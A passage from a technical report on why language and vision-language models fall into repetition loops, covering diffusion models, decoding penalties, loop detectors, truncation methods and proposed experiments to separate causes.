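| ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.8 billion | 22.2% | 36.8% |
| | 2 billion | 59.4% | 77.7% |

Forcing an answer helped the smaller model very little on the mathematics, as we would expect if it had got stuck before solving the problem. On the screenshots, it raised the larger model's accuracy by 18 points. A random click would rarely hit the target, so the model must often have located the target before it was forced to answer. In one published example, the smaller model repeated the same position estimates until it reached the cap.

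In such cases the model only has to end its reasoning, so a hard step is a poor explanation for the loop, as it is for the Phi-4 reasoning models, which often loop after answering. Hard steps probably explain some loops in image reasoning, especially on mathematics, but not all of them.

### Models that fill in many tokens at once

Diffusion vision-language models are the hardest case for the text-based explanations because they repeat themselves without writing from left to right. They start with a fixed number of identical mask tokens. At every step, they predict a token for each remaining mask and keep only the most confident predictions. Each position can attend to those on both sides.

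*Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (Hong, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) found that models repeated themselves more when they generated text in fewer steps. The models described 100 photographs in 64 tokens each, using between 4 and 32 steps, so they filled an average of 16 blanks per step at the low end and two at the high end. One model described "a prominent clock clock tower" that stretched "from the the left to the the right".

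A model that fills several blanks at once can repeat a word without copying it. Suppose that "the" belongs in one of two neighbouring blanks but never in both. It has a probability of 40% in each, and no other word exceeds 10% in either. If the model fills one blank with "the" first, it can use that word as context and fill the other with something else. If it fills both at once with the most probable word, it writes "the the".

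Hong and colleagues also explain which tokens repeat. A few tokens, including "the", the comma, the full stop, the space and the line break, accounted for more than 95% of the repeats. The model also assigns these tokens the highest probability when given a mask token with no text or image around it. In the last layer, the internal state of such a mask token is close to the state produced by an average of the whole vocabulary. The states of mask tokens in real outputs also shift toward that average, more so when the model uses fewer steps. When a mask token has received too little information from its surroundings, the model seems to default to these few tokens.

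The researchers weakened this direction at the last layer and, separately, strengthened attention to distant image patches. In the diffusion model LaViDa, weakening the direction raised the score for detailed image descriptions from 8.3 to 56.1. The attention change alone left it at 8.3, so weak attention to the image was not the main cause of that failure. The low score partly reflects descriptions that ended too early, since the same bias can also favour the end token.

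The evidence for this particular direction is less clear. With the attention change, LaViDa scored 39.5 on describing marked regions of an image. Weakening the proposed direction raised the score to 44.0, but so did weakening random directions. These scores measure task performance, not repetition, but they suggest that some of the benefit does not depend on removing the mask token's bias.

The January 2026 study *Context Tokens are Anchors* examined why diffusion models repeat themselves when they use a cache. With a cache, the model updates only some of its earlier calculations at each step, so a blank may receive outdated information about its neighbours.

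In normal generation, attention gradually concentrated on context tokens, the tokens next to the one the model was predicting. Uncertainty about these tokens fell in the deeper layers. With the cache, attention scattered, and uncertainty stayed high where the output repeated. The researchers countered this by strengthening attention to nearby tokens and making the model less likely to accept a prediction whose neighbours were still uncertain. This cut the rate of identical neighbouring tokens by up to 92%.

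Once a loop is established in a text-only reasoning model, the next token becomes almost certain, not highly uncertain. The two diffusion studies also differ, since one shifts attention towards nearby tokens and the other towards the distant image. But in both studies, the model commits to a token before it has enough information from the rest of the sequence.

These results show that a diffusion model can repeat itself without an earlier copy in its context, since it can fill two neighbouring blanks in the same step. Repetition therefore does not always require self-reinforcement or copying heads. It also does not always require a return to an earlier decision or a failure to choose the end token, because the length of the output is fixed in advance. Repetitive training data and selection of the most probable token remain possible causes, since diffusion models also learn from text and usually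 keep their most confident predictions.

The repeats in diffusion models, though, are mostly doubled function words, such as "the the", which are very different from a paragraph that repeats until the token cap. Causes that aren't needed to produce doubled words in diffusion models may still be necessary for these longer loops.

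## Preventing or interrupting loops during generation

Antidoom reduces loops by retraining the model. Operators who run someone else's model can usually only change the decoding settings or interrupt the output. How well these remedies work gives some evidence about what causes loops.

### Raising the temperature

Developers of reasoning models generally advise against greedy decoding because it leads to repetition. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali et al., 2025) reports that the usual recommendation for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ is a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7. The advice seems to have changed little since then. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested six open models at their developers' recommended settings, which included a temperature of 0.6 for every model, even the recent Qwen3.6-35B.

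Sampling at a moderate temperature removes much of the repetition. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured the share of paragraphs in a chain of thought that were nearly identical in meaning to an earlier one. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GPQA Diamond, this share fell from 73% at temperature 0 to 25% at 0.6.

The benefit depends on the kind of loop. The table averages the LoopBench rates that Duan and colleagues give for twelve open reasoning models.

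| Temperature | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.7% | 26.4% |
| 0.6 | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| 1.0 | 18.0% | 3.1% |

At temperature 1, repeated sentences became rare, but numerical loops were nearly as common as at 0.6. The number of candidate tokens also rose with the temperature, so temperature may not account for the whole change. A repeated sentence often opens with a word such as "Wait", where several continuations have similar probabilities and sampling can easily pick a different one. In a calculation, one digit may be so much more probable than the others that sampling still picks it at the higher temperature. Some of the remaining numerical loops may also be correct answers with long runs of zeros.

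Raising the temperature does not correct a model's failure to learn a step. In the star-graph task, the model's walks at temperature 1 were still much longer than a perfect learner's.

Top-p can cancel the benefit of sampling by leaving only the token that continues the loop. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. Some programs apply the temperature before top-p, and a temperature below 1 makes the leading token more probable. With a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, an original probability of 0.823, rather than 0.9, is then enough to lock the position.

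Chen and Wang measured how often this happens by feeding eleven models passages repeated up to 200 times. With a top-p of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, were locked at every token through the last ten copies, compared with none without top-p.

Removing top-p helped less in practice. Qwen3-4B wrote 360 structured outputs, such as tables and lists, each capped at 3,000 tokens. It looped until the cap in 59 of them at the recommended settings and in 53 at the same temperature without top-p or top-k. Without those limits, the model could leave a loop at any token, but the chance was too small to matter within 3,000 tokens. At temperature 1, the number of outputs that looped until the cap fell to 24. The same change eliminated such loops in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share of requested items it produced fell from 66% to 47%.

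### Penalising words already used

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, proposed the repetition penalty so that a model could use greedy decoding without repeating itself. The rule divides the score $x_i$ of every token already generated by a constant $\theta$:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp\big(x_i/(T\theta_i)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(x_j/(T\theta_j)\big)},\qquad \theta_i=\begin{cases}\theta & \text{if token } i \text{ has appeared}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

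Here $T$ is the temperature. Keskar and colleagues recommended a $\theta$ of about 1.2.

Suppose a used token has a score of 5.0 and a new one has 4.6. Greedy decoding would choose the used token. With a penalty of 1.2, its score drops to $5.0/1.2=4.17$, and the new token wins. The choice flips whenever the gap between the two scores is smaller than

$$5.0\times\left(1-\frac{1}{1.2}\right)=0.83.$$

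If further repetition raises the used token's score to 7.0, the penalty lowers it only to 5.83, and the loop continues. The penalty is therefore more useful against the first repeat than against an established loop, as expected if repetition reinforces itself.

The original rule also makes a used token more probable when its score is negative, because dividing the score by 1.2 brings it closer to zero. Most programs now multiply negative scores by the penalty instead, but Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, shows that the penalty's effect still depends on where the scores lie relative to zero. That position is arbitrary, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If both scores in the example were 5 lower, at 0.0 and −0.4, the penalty would leave the used token at 0.0 and the choice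 would not flip.

Hollows tested five models, adding 5 to all scores in one run and subtracting 5 in another. With a penalty of 1.3, between 58% and 96% of greedily chosen tokens differed between the two runs. A penalty that works well for one model may therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

The repetition penalty does the most harm where text has to repeat. JSON needs the same brackets, commas and quotation marks throughout, and tables and program code also depend on repeated symbols. When Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON for 200 real-world specifications, 97% of the outputs were valid without a penalty, 95.5% with a penalty of 1.1, and 23% with a penalty of 1.3.

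Early in a calculation, the penalty favours digits that have not yet appeared, whether or not they are correct. Once all ten have appeared, it lowers all their scores and, if those scores are positive, no longer changes which digit ranks first. This may be one reason numerical loops were common on LoopBench even though Duan and colleagues applied a penalty of 1.1 to every open model.

Other common penalties subtract from the score instead. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every token that has already appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time a token appears. Xie and colleagues tested all three penalties on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at temperature 0.6.

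| Setting | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 89.8% | 90.8% | 37.9% | 43.4% |
| Repetition penalty | 86.1% | 87.2% | 25.8% | 49.5% |
| Presence penalty | 89.6% | 89.8% | 41.7% | 48.5% |
| Frequency penalty | 78.5% | 43.8% | 13.3% | 36.9% |

The repetition penalty lowered accuracy on all three mathematics benchmarks but raised it on GPQA Diamond, where the model repeated itself most. The frequency penalty did badly on every benchmark, probably because a long solution uses common tokens hundreds of times. Ginart and colleagues give an example from QwQ-32B in which one token repeats until its penalty grows too large, then another takes its place.

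Stronger penalties reduced accuracy in video descriptions too. All these rules act on single words, but a loop and a sound argument may contain much the same words. The loop differs in repeating them in the same order.

### Blocking repeated sequences

A program can instead forbid any sequence of $n$ tokens from appearing twice. If $n$ is 3 and the text already contains "the red car", the program gives "car" a probability of zero whenever the last two tokens are "the red". This makes long exact loops impossible, but it also rules out refrains, quotations and repeated formulas, and it doesn't stop the model from restating the same idea in other words.

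Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Repeat Yourself* that blocking lowered Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy by at least ten percentage points on both GSM8K and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Their alternative, called DRY, penalises repeated sequences without forbidding them. If the last $m$ tokens match an earlier passage, the program lowers the score of the token that followed that passage. With the usual settings, it subtracts

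$$0.8\times 1.75^{\,m-2}$$

for matches of at least two tokens. The penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 4.3 for five and about 70 for ten. To protect formatting, a match cannot extend across a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk.

In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, DRY reduced the share of tokens that extended a repeat of four or more tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. Weidmann and colleagues found no loss of accuracy with the 70-billion-parameter model. But Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points in a Qwen and a Llama model. They point out that mathematical derivations constantly reuse expressions, which DRY penalises after only a few matching tokens. Since both studies used GSM8K, the choice of task cannot explain the whole disagreement. The larger model may score the correct token far enough above the alternatives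 that it still ranks first after the penalty.

DRY also misses some loops. It restarts its match at each line break, so in a loop of short lines the match stays short and the penalty doesn't grow. In tests on six models, all 199 loops that remained under DRY had at most seven tokens between line breaks or similar marks.

Chen and Wang therefore added a penalty that grows with the number of copies instead of their length. It starts once the same 24 tokens have led to the same next token at least twice, and triples with each further occurrence. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 150 loops reached the cap with DRY alone, one with the new penalty alone, and none with both. With the new penalty alone, accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks returned to its original level. The main drawback was that DRY, with or without the new penalty, cut the success rate on requests to repeat text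 word for word from over 90% to about 10%.

With the new penalty alone, loops appeared in 92 of the 1,800 outputs, but nearly all of them ended before the cap. A growing penalty can therefore break loops after they start, which fits the view that one mechanism starts a loop and another sustains it.

Breaking the loops produced few additional answers. For Qwen3-4B, the two penalties together reduced the number of loops reaching the 3,000-token cap from 59 to 0 out of 360 outputs, but the share of outputs with finished reasoning rose only from 62% to 66%, or by about 12 outputs. The low cap may explain part of this. The result still resembles that of Fan and colleagues, whose edit to a vision-language model removed most loops but left many answers unfinished.

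### Raising an alarm before the loop

A program can also detect loops during generation, most simply by checking for exact repetition. For instance, *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) counts an output as looping when it ends with a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row.

Duan and colleagues tried to give an earlier warning of statement loops. They used their linear classifier, which tells looping from normal states, to give each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$. Because single sentences can score high by chance, a cumulative sum keeps track of how far the scores exceed their normal average $r$:

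$$S_i=\max\big(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r\big)$$

The sum grows while scores stay high and falls back towards zero when they drop. The program raises an alarm when $S_i$ stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Suppose $r$ is 0.2 and four sentences score 0.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.0. The sum is then 0, 0.7, 1.7 and 2.5. If the threshold is 1.5 and the sum must stay above it for two sentences in a row, the program raises the alarm at the fourth sentence.

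In tests on eight reasoning models, the alarm preceded 64% to 76% of the loops. In those cases it came an average of 37 to 51 sentences early, or roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, which fits the finding that trouble starts before the wording repeats. It went off in 24% to 34% of outputs that never looped. Without the requirement of several sentences in a row, the false alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

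These rates come from test sets in which about half the outputs looped. When loops are rarer, a larger share of the alarms are false. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the alarm caught 74% of loops and wrongly flagged 24% of the outputs that didn't loop. If 100 of 1,000 outputs looped, it would correctly flag 74 and wrongly flag 216, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers closer monitoring, but not if it ends the output.

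Token probabilities alone make a poor alarm. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, analysed a monitor that adds up

$$\log p(x_t)+H_t,$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of the chosen token and $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Under sampling, this quantity averages zero whether or not the text is sound. In an established loop, $p(x_t)$ is close to 1 and $H_t$ is close to 0, so both terms nearly vanish and the monitor registers almost nothing.

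Another cumulative-sum alarm also measures repeated wording. Its first version went off in more than 90% of outputs because its normal level had been set too low. After calibration, about 60% of its alarms came in outputs that failed, compared with an overall failure rate of 38%. The tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, where loops were rare and running out of tokens was a much more common failure. The cap was only 2,048 tokens, so some of those outputs might have finished with a higher cap.

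### Cutting out the repetition

Xie and colleagues let the repetition begin, then remove it. Their program, WordSaladChopper, works in three steps:

1. A linear classifier reads the model's internal state at the end of each paragraph and judges whether the paragraph is repetitive.
2. After two repetitive paragraphs in a row, the program deletes the text from that point on.
3. It adds a short prompt and lets the model continue with a fixed number of extra tokens.

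The results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B show how much this saves.

| Benchmark | Temperature | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0 | 4,925 | 3,399 | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 3,597 | 3,215 | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0 | 12,974 | 6,027 | 44.9% | 42.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.6 | 6,201 | 5,345 | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.6 | 15,305 | 12,239 | 37.9% | 36.3% |

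The savings are much larger at temperature 0, where there is more repetition to remove. The third step, letting the model continue, is needed to preserve accuracy. On GSM8K at temperature 0.6, cutting alone lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 78.2%, and continuing after the cut restored it to 89.7%. The model could evidently still solve many of these problems once the repeated text was gone.

A model that writes two repetitive paragraphs in a row is not always stuck. At temperature 0, 96% of the paragraphs after the first such run on GPQA Diamond were repetitive, but at 0.6 the share was 43% on GPQA Diamond and 14% on AIME 2025. At 0.6, the cut therefore also removes new reasoning, some of which may be useful. Xie and colleagues also report that some outputs looped again after the cut, as one would expect if the original difficulty remained.

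### Checking saved transcriptions

Sometimes a library or archive has only the finished transcriptions of its pages, without the model's internal states or a record of why each output stopped. Van Strien proposes three checks for this case.

The first check looks for several outputs in a batch that share exactly the same highest token count. Ordinary pages vary in length, so a shared maximum is probably the cap. In 20 runs on old natural-history books, this check used the token counts recorded by the server and found all 768 outputs that had reached the cap, with no false flags.

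If the operator knows the cap, the second check counts the tokens in each saved output. Converting text back into tokens can give a slightly different count, so van Strien allows a margin of eight tokens. The check found 721 of 749 looped pages, again with no false flags. Most of the misses were extreme cases, such as a single character repeated thousands of times.

The third check doesn't require knowing the cap. It compresses the last 500 characters of any output longer than 3,000 characters and flags the page if the result is less than 30% of the original size. Repetitive text compresses well because compression programs replace a repeated passage with a reference to the earlier one. The end of OvisOCR2's output about the quick brown fox shrank to 11.6% of its size. Checking only the end helps because a long, correct transcription before the loop would make the whole text less compressible.

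This check found 736 of the 749 looped pages and wrongly flagged 51 of about 40,000 normal ones. Van Strien chose the thresholds using the same pages, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. On a second collection, the check found 392 of 412 loops, with 75 false flags. Tables with empty cells and index pages with rows of dots can compress just as well as loops, so the check can mistake them for loops. It can also miss a loop that counts upwards because the numbers change in every line.

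The first two checks show only that an output was cut off. In the natural-history books, nearly every page that was cut off had looped, because the caps were far above the length of a real page, but most of the dense newspaper pages that were cut off had not looped. A looped page needs another attempt or another model, while a page that was too long needs a higher cap.

### Forcing an end to the reasoning

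An operator can also tell a looping model to finish. Duan and colleagues inserted "Conclude now and provide the answer" after a sentence had repeated three times. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then closed its chain of thought in 80% of cases, and in 88% when the early alarm triggered the instruction instead. In numerical loops, eleven models closed their chains of thought within about 4,000 tokens in 58% to 80% of cases. A small change to the context is often enough to end a loop, although these figures don't measure whether the answers were correct.

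A more direct method is to insert the marker that normally separates the chain of thought from the answer. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes keep reasoning after it. They tested four models with two methods for ending reasoning early, and counted how often the model later wrote the marker itself. QwQ-32B did so in 34% of outputs with one method and 23% with the other, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did so in 16% and 28%. The rate was below 3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-14B, so size alone does not explain the difference.

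The text before the second marker looked like unfinished reasoning and often used "Wait". In a closer analysis, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B never did this when it had ended its reasoning by itself. The rate rose with the share of reasoning the program had cut off, reaching about 40% when at least nine tenths was missing.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to the inserted marker was too weak, so they increased it. On MATH-500, this stopped the extra reasoning in about four fifths of the affected outputs and reduced their average answer length from 1,678 to 777 tokens. But accuracy on those outputs fell from 92% to 80%, so some of the extra reasoning had been useful.

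The study examined reasoning that a program cuts short to save tokens, and it did not test loops. It still shows that an operator cannot rely on the marker alone to stop a loop, and that the answer needs its own token cap.

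## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Most of the evidence on looping comes from comparing models that differ in several ways at once, or from remedies that could have worked for more than one reason. Five experiments would separate the explanations better. Pipis and colleagues suggested adding hints to training traces, and Cao and colleagues suggested retraining video models on different captions. The other three are new to this report and combine published methods. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have run any of the five in full, but several studies include parts of them.

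### One definition for text and images

Two definitions of a loop can give very different loop rates for the same outputs. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* applied two detectors to 400 outputs from Qwen3.5-4B. Liquid AI's detector found 181 loops and the paper's own detector found 74. If a text experiment used one detector and a video experiment used the other, their loop rates would barely be comparable.

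Pipis and colleagues count an output as looping if a 30-token sequence appears at least 20 times. This rule is a reasonable common standard because the exact sequence length matters little. In their nine reasoning models, sequences of 20 and 40 tokens gave loop rates within five percentage points of each other under greedy decoding. To apply the rule to images too, researchers would need to count with a single tokenizer, because models divide text into tokens differently, and use the same high token cap everywhere, say 16,384 tokens, since a cap of 1,024 hides many loops. They should exclude pages whose correct transcription already meets the rule.

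The rule still misses some obvious failures. Google's Gemma 4 E2B, asked to list the 88 constellations, wrote "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. The entry numbers kept changing, so no 30-token sequence recurred.

A check for semantic loops would catch such cases. Readers who don't know which condition an output came from could examine every capped output without an exact loop, along with a random sample of the rest. They would mark a semantic loop if the same step or claim returned at least five times with nothing new in between. This rule works for both proofs and video descriptions. Grouping sentences by the model's internal states, as Duan and colleagues did, could provide a first pass, but any automatic detector needs checking against human judgement. In a blind check of 81 outputs, the detector from the Gemma experiments found 82% of the loops, and 88% of the outputs it flagged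 had real loops.

Onset and persistence also need separate measures. Onset is the share of prompts on which a loop begins. For persistence, Chen and Wang show that researchers can calculate how long a loop would last without waiting for one. They put $k$ copies of a passage into the context and compute $Q_j$, the probability that the model completes another copy after $j$ copies. The chance of at least $m$ more copies is then

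$$\prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1}Q_j.$$

If the next three values are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, the loop has an 84% chance of continuing for three more copies. Every model can receive the same passages, so the measure works even for models that rarely loop on their own. Some passages should come from real loops, because natural and supplied repetition differ inside the network.

### Training with and without long repeated passages

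The first new experiment would train two groups of models from scratch, matched in architecture, size and amount of training text. One group's training text would include a small share of documents in which a long passage repeats many times. The other group would get the same documents, but with the extra copies replaced by other text from the same source. Both groups would then train on the same reasoning traces. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the group that saw the repeated passages.

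| Explanation | Onset | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Rare looping documents teach models to continue loops | About the same | Higher |
| Models repeat themselves as much as their training text does | Higher | Higher |
| Models learn to copy from ordinary text, and this sustains loops | About the same | About the same, high in both groups |
| Hard steps start loops | About the same, higher on hard problems in both groups | No prediction |

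The one-in-a-thousand experiment on star graphs supports the first row, but only for small networks. Li and colleagues (2023) greatly reduced repetition in GPT-2 models by changing their training text, but did not separate the onset of repetition from its persistence.

The main confound is that training can also repeat text across documents or use the same document more than once. Vera Zúñiga (2026) ran into this problem when testing 17 existing models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. Each model received only the last two tokens and always output the most probable next one. Zúñiga counted how many of 96 random starts ended with one token repeating forever. The share was 46% for Pythia-410M and 43% for a version trained on the same collection with near-duplicates removed.

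That result is weaker evidence against the training-data explanation than it seems. The collection without near-duplicates was smaller, so the second model was trained on about one and a half passes through it, with much of the text used twice.

The same test suggests that something besides training text also contributes. GPT-Neo 125M and Pythia-160M are transformers of similar size trained on the same collection, but GPT-Neo ended in a repeated token from 5% of starts and Pythia from 43%. It is unclear how far this applies to long reasoning, because adding nine tokens of context can change a model's result on this test.

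### Hints at the hard steps

Pipis and colleagues suggest adding brief hints to a teacher's traces at the points where the student has a high loss. In the problem about two-letter words, the hint could be the question "How would the last word begin if two letters from H to L formed a pair?" A fair test needs three groups of students: one trained on the traces with hints, one on the same traces with equally long additions at easy steps instead, and one on the original traces.

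If hard steps cause loops, hints at those steps should reduce onset the most, especially on hard problems. They should hardly affect whether a loop continues once several copies of the repeated text are in the context. If the extra text helps only by making restatements a smaller part of the training data, it should help equally in both places. If overused words such as "Wait" are the cause, neither kind of addition should help much, as long as all three sets of traces use those words equally often.

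The biggest difficulty with the design is that the student has to write the hints itself when it solves a new problem. If it cannot produce a hint, writing the hint has just become the new hard step. Researchers should therefore confirm that both the hint and the step after it are easier to predict than the original step was. A high loss can also reflect an arbitrary choice between words, such as "So" and "Therefore". Sampling several continuations from each point would show whether the student fails to make progress there.

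The students should learn from a fixed set of traces, because on-policy distillation can itself increase repetition. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Demystifying OPD*. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher scored long, repetitive responses highly even before training began, although it rarely wrote them.

Researchers also need to compare the groups at several stages of training. When the researchers behind the Gemma experiments trained Qwen3.5-4B with Liquid AI's Antidoom method, the version they stopped early produced no loops on 400 prompts. The version trained for a full pass through the examples produced 23 or 26, depending on the detector.

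The closest partial results come from star graphs, where either shortening the branches or training on walks that favoured untried options removed loops under greedy decoding. No published study appears to have tested hints on a real reasoning model.

### Switching off copying before or after a loop starts

To test whether copying mechanisms start loops or only sustain them, researchers could switch the mechanisms off at different times. They would first collect looping outputs under greedy decoding and mark where each loop begins. In one arm, they would switch off the induction heads or repetition features for the 500 tokens before that point, then restore them so that copying is not also suppressed during the loop. In the other arm, they would do the same for 500 tokens starting at the third copy. They would record whether the output loops at any later point, whether it ends, and whether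 the answer is correct.

If these parts both start and sustain loops, suppression should work in both arms. If they only sustain loops, it should work mainly in the late arm. If a hard step is the underlying cause, suppression should add few correct answers in either arm, because the model would still be stuck and might restate the same idea in new words.

Almost any disturbance can change what a model generates under greedy decoding, so both arms need controls in which researchers switch off random heads or features for the same length of time. An intervention can also make loops more frequent. When Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an existing one called AUSteer, AUSteer raised the loop rate of Qwen2.5-VL 3B from 32% to 84% on one set of prompts.

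*Qwen-Scope* (2026) identified features whose activation rises sharply when endless repetition begins. Strengthening these features increased repetition and weakening them reduced it. However, they seem to represent repetition in general, including harmless repetition, so suppressing them early could damage calculations that need to reuse symbols. Suppressing only one kind of component may also have too little effect, since the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes repetition to attention heads, neurons and features acting together.

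The Gemma experiments come closest to this design, although their edits stayed in place for the whole output. Across four Gemma 4 models, the edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs on new prompts and random seeds. In the E4B model, changing three neurons reduced loops from 18 to 2 in 96 outputs, a larger reduction than any of five random edits of the same size produced. In the 26B model, the chosen edit did no better than random ones.

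A similar edit removed the detected repetition from 111 outputs of Qwen3.5-4B, but 54 of these still ran to the token cap. In longer outputs from the two largest Gemma models, loops often gave way to continual self-correction. In one output, the model revised the title of a television episode for thousands of tokens. Both results fit the view that copying sustains loops while another problem keeps the model from finishing.

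A test that needs fewer resources could use models that developers have already trained to avoid starting loops, such as the six in *Jais 3*. Giving each model text that already repeats a passage, before and after that training, would show whether the training also made loops easier to escape.

### Captions that differ in length and wording

The retraining that Cao and colleagues suggest should vary length and wording separately, because longer captions tend to repeat more. In LLaVA-Video-178K, 26% of captions repeat a five-token sequence within the first 150 words, and 86% do so within the first 300.

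The experiment would train copies of one backbone on the same videos with four sets of captions, all covering the same facts. Two sets would have about 150 words per caption and two about 600. At each length, one set would use a full description, such as "the man in the black jacket", every time a person reappears, and the other would use "he" or a varied phrase.

If long captions teach a model to keep writing after it has run out of content, both long sets should produce more loops, and the end token should stay improbable after the model has mentioned the last fact. If repetitive wording is the cause, it should increase looping at both lengths. If the backbone determines looping, all four models should loop about equally often. If loss of attention to the video is the cause, then before looping begins, the models that loop more should respond less to changes in the video.

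The main confound is padding, because a 600-word caption with the same facts as a 150-word one has to contain some. A fifth set of long captions with more facts would separate the effect of length from that of padding. Researchers should also compare the models' descriptions at equal length.

The existing evidence is mixed. When Cao and colleagues cut descriptions to 150 words, 30% of those by LLaVA-Video-7B and 59% of those by its Video-Only version contained a repeated five-token sequence. The share was 26% in the captions the models learned from, so repetition in the training text does not fully explain repetition in the models' descriptions.

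Some of the repeated wording probably comes from the training captions. For LLaVA-Video-7B, 39% of the repeated sequences appear word for word in its training captions, compared with at most 23% in collections it wasn't trained on. For the Video-Only version, the share is 21%, which is no higher than an unrelated collection can reach by chance.

### Changing the image or the model midway

The last experiment would stop an output partway, change either the image or the model, and then let the output continue. Researchers would do this 500 tokens before a loop starts, after the second copy of the repeated text, and after the tenth. They would make the same changes at matching lengths in drifting outputs and normal long answers.

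Replacing the image or switching to a stronger model after the tenth copy mostly tests self-reinforcement. If the loop sustains itself, neither change should end it. Making the same changes before the loop starts can distinguish the other explanations. If the image has lost its influence, replacing it should have less effect on outputs that are about to loop than on normal answers of the same length. If a hard step is the cause, a stronger model should get past that step, and a new image should help only if it makes the problem easier.

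The prefix test with QwQ-32B and the experiments by Yu and colleagues already provide partial results for the model exchange. A teacher can often avoid a loop that is about to begin, but it usually continues one that is under way. We therefore learn almost nothing about how the models differ by exchanging them after a loop has started.

Several 2026 studies swapped the image during reasoning, though not to study loops. They differ in how much the model recomputes after the swap. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), models reprocessed their whole context with the new image. Models, especially reasoning models, became worse at re-examining the image as the preceding reasoning grew longer.

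*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) replaced only the stored calculations for the image. It kept those for the text, which may still carry information from the old image. Using both methods would show how much the model relies on that information.

That study also has good controls. Replacing an image with itself left the output unchanged in all 59 tests, so the replacement procedure did no damage. In another control, the new image differed only in a detail that did not affect the answer.

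*ReMAP* (2026) kept the text fixed, blanked the image or shuffled its patches, and counted how often the most probable next token changed. These changes became rarer as normal reasoning went on, so an experiment on loops would have to find a steeper decline than this before the repetition starts.

Measuring the end token's probability throughout an output would help to separate loops from drift. If outputs continue because the stopping signal is weak, the probability should be low before any repetition begins, even when the answer is complete, and it should also be low in drifting outputs. If repetition makes the end token less likely, the probability should fall only as the repeated text accumulates. In normal long answers, it should rise once the answer is complete.

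A fair comparison of end-token probabilities uses only positions where the output could reasonably end, such as the ends of sentences. Cao and colleagues found an average end-token probability of zero at the first repeated five-token sequence, but such a sequence often falls in the middle of a sentence, where no model should stop. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) found that base models and their further-trained versions often use different special tokens to stop, so researchers should add up the probabilities of all the tokens that can end an output. They should separately track the marker that closes the chain of thought.

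### How many prompts are enough

Suppose that one model loops on 10% of prompts and another on 5%. A test at the 5% significance level that should detect this difference 80% of the time needs

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts per model, where $p_1=0.10$, $p_2=0.05$ and $\bar p=0.075$ is their average. The numerator is about 1.086 and the denominator is 0.0025, so $n$ is about 435. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt usually reduces this number.

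Testing more prompts is more useful than sampling each prompt many times, because some prompts cause far more loops than others. Without written reasoning, Gemma 4 E2B looped in 7 of 64 outputs (11%) across eight prompts, and all seven loops came from the request to list constellations. Running that request 100 more times would give a more precise loop rate for it but wouldn't show how often other requests cause loops.

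If $\rho$ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt, $r$ outputs per prompt are worth only

$$\frac{r}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.9. The experiment would then need about 229 prompts and 4,580 outputs per model, instead of 435 prompts with one output each. Even an unlimited number of outputs per prompt could not bring the requirement below 218 prompts.

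In the Gemma experiments, the reductions in the E4B and 31B models were statistically clear when the researchers treated outputs as independent. When they allowed for the small number of prompts, the interval for each model included zero. Only the combined reduction across all four models, 8.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 18.0), remained distinguishable from zero.

The three experiments that train models need several training runs per condition, as well as a large set of prompts. Two models trained the same way can loop at different rates because of their random starting weights or the order of their training examples. With one model per condition, 435 prompts could show that the models differ, but not that the training text caused the difference. Repeating the training is practical for small models but is probably the main obstacle for large ones.
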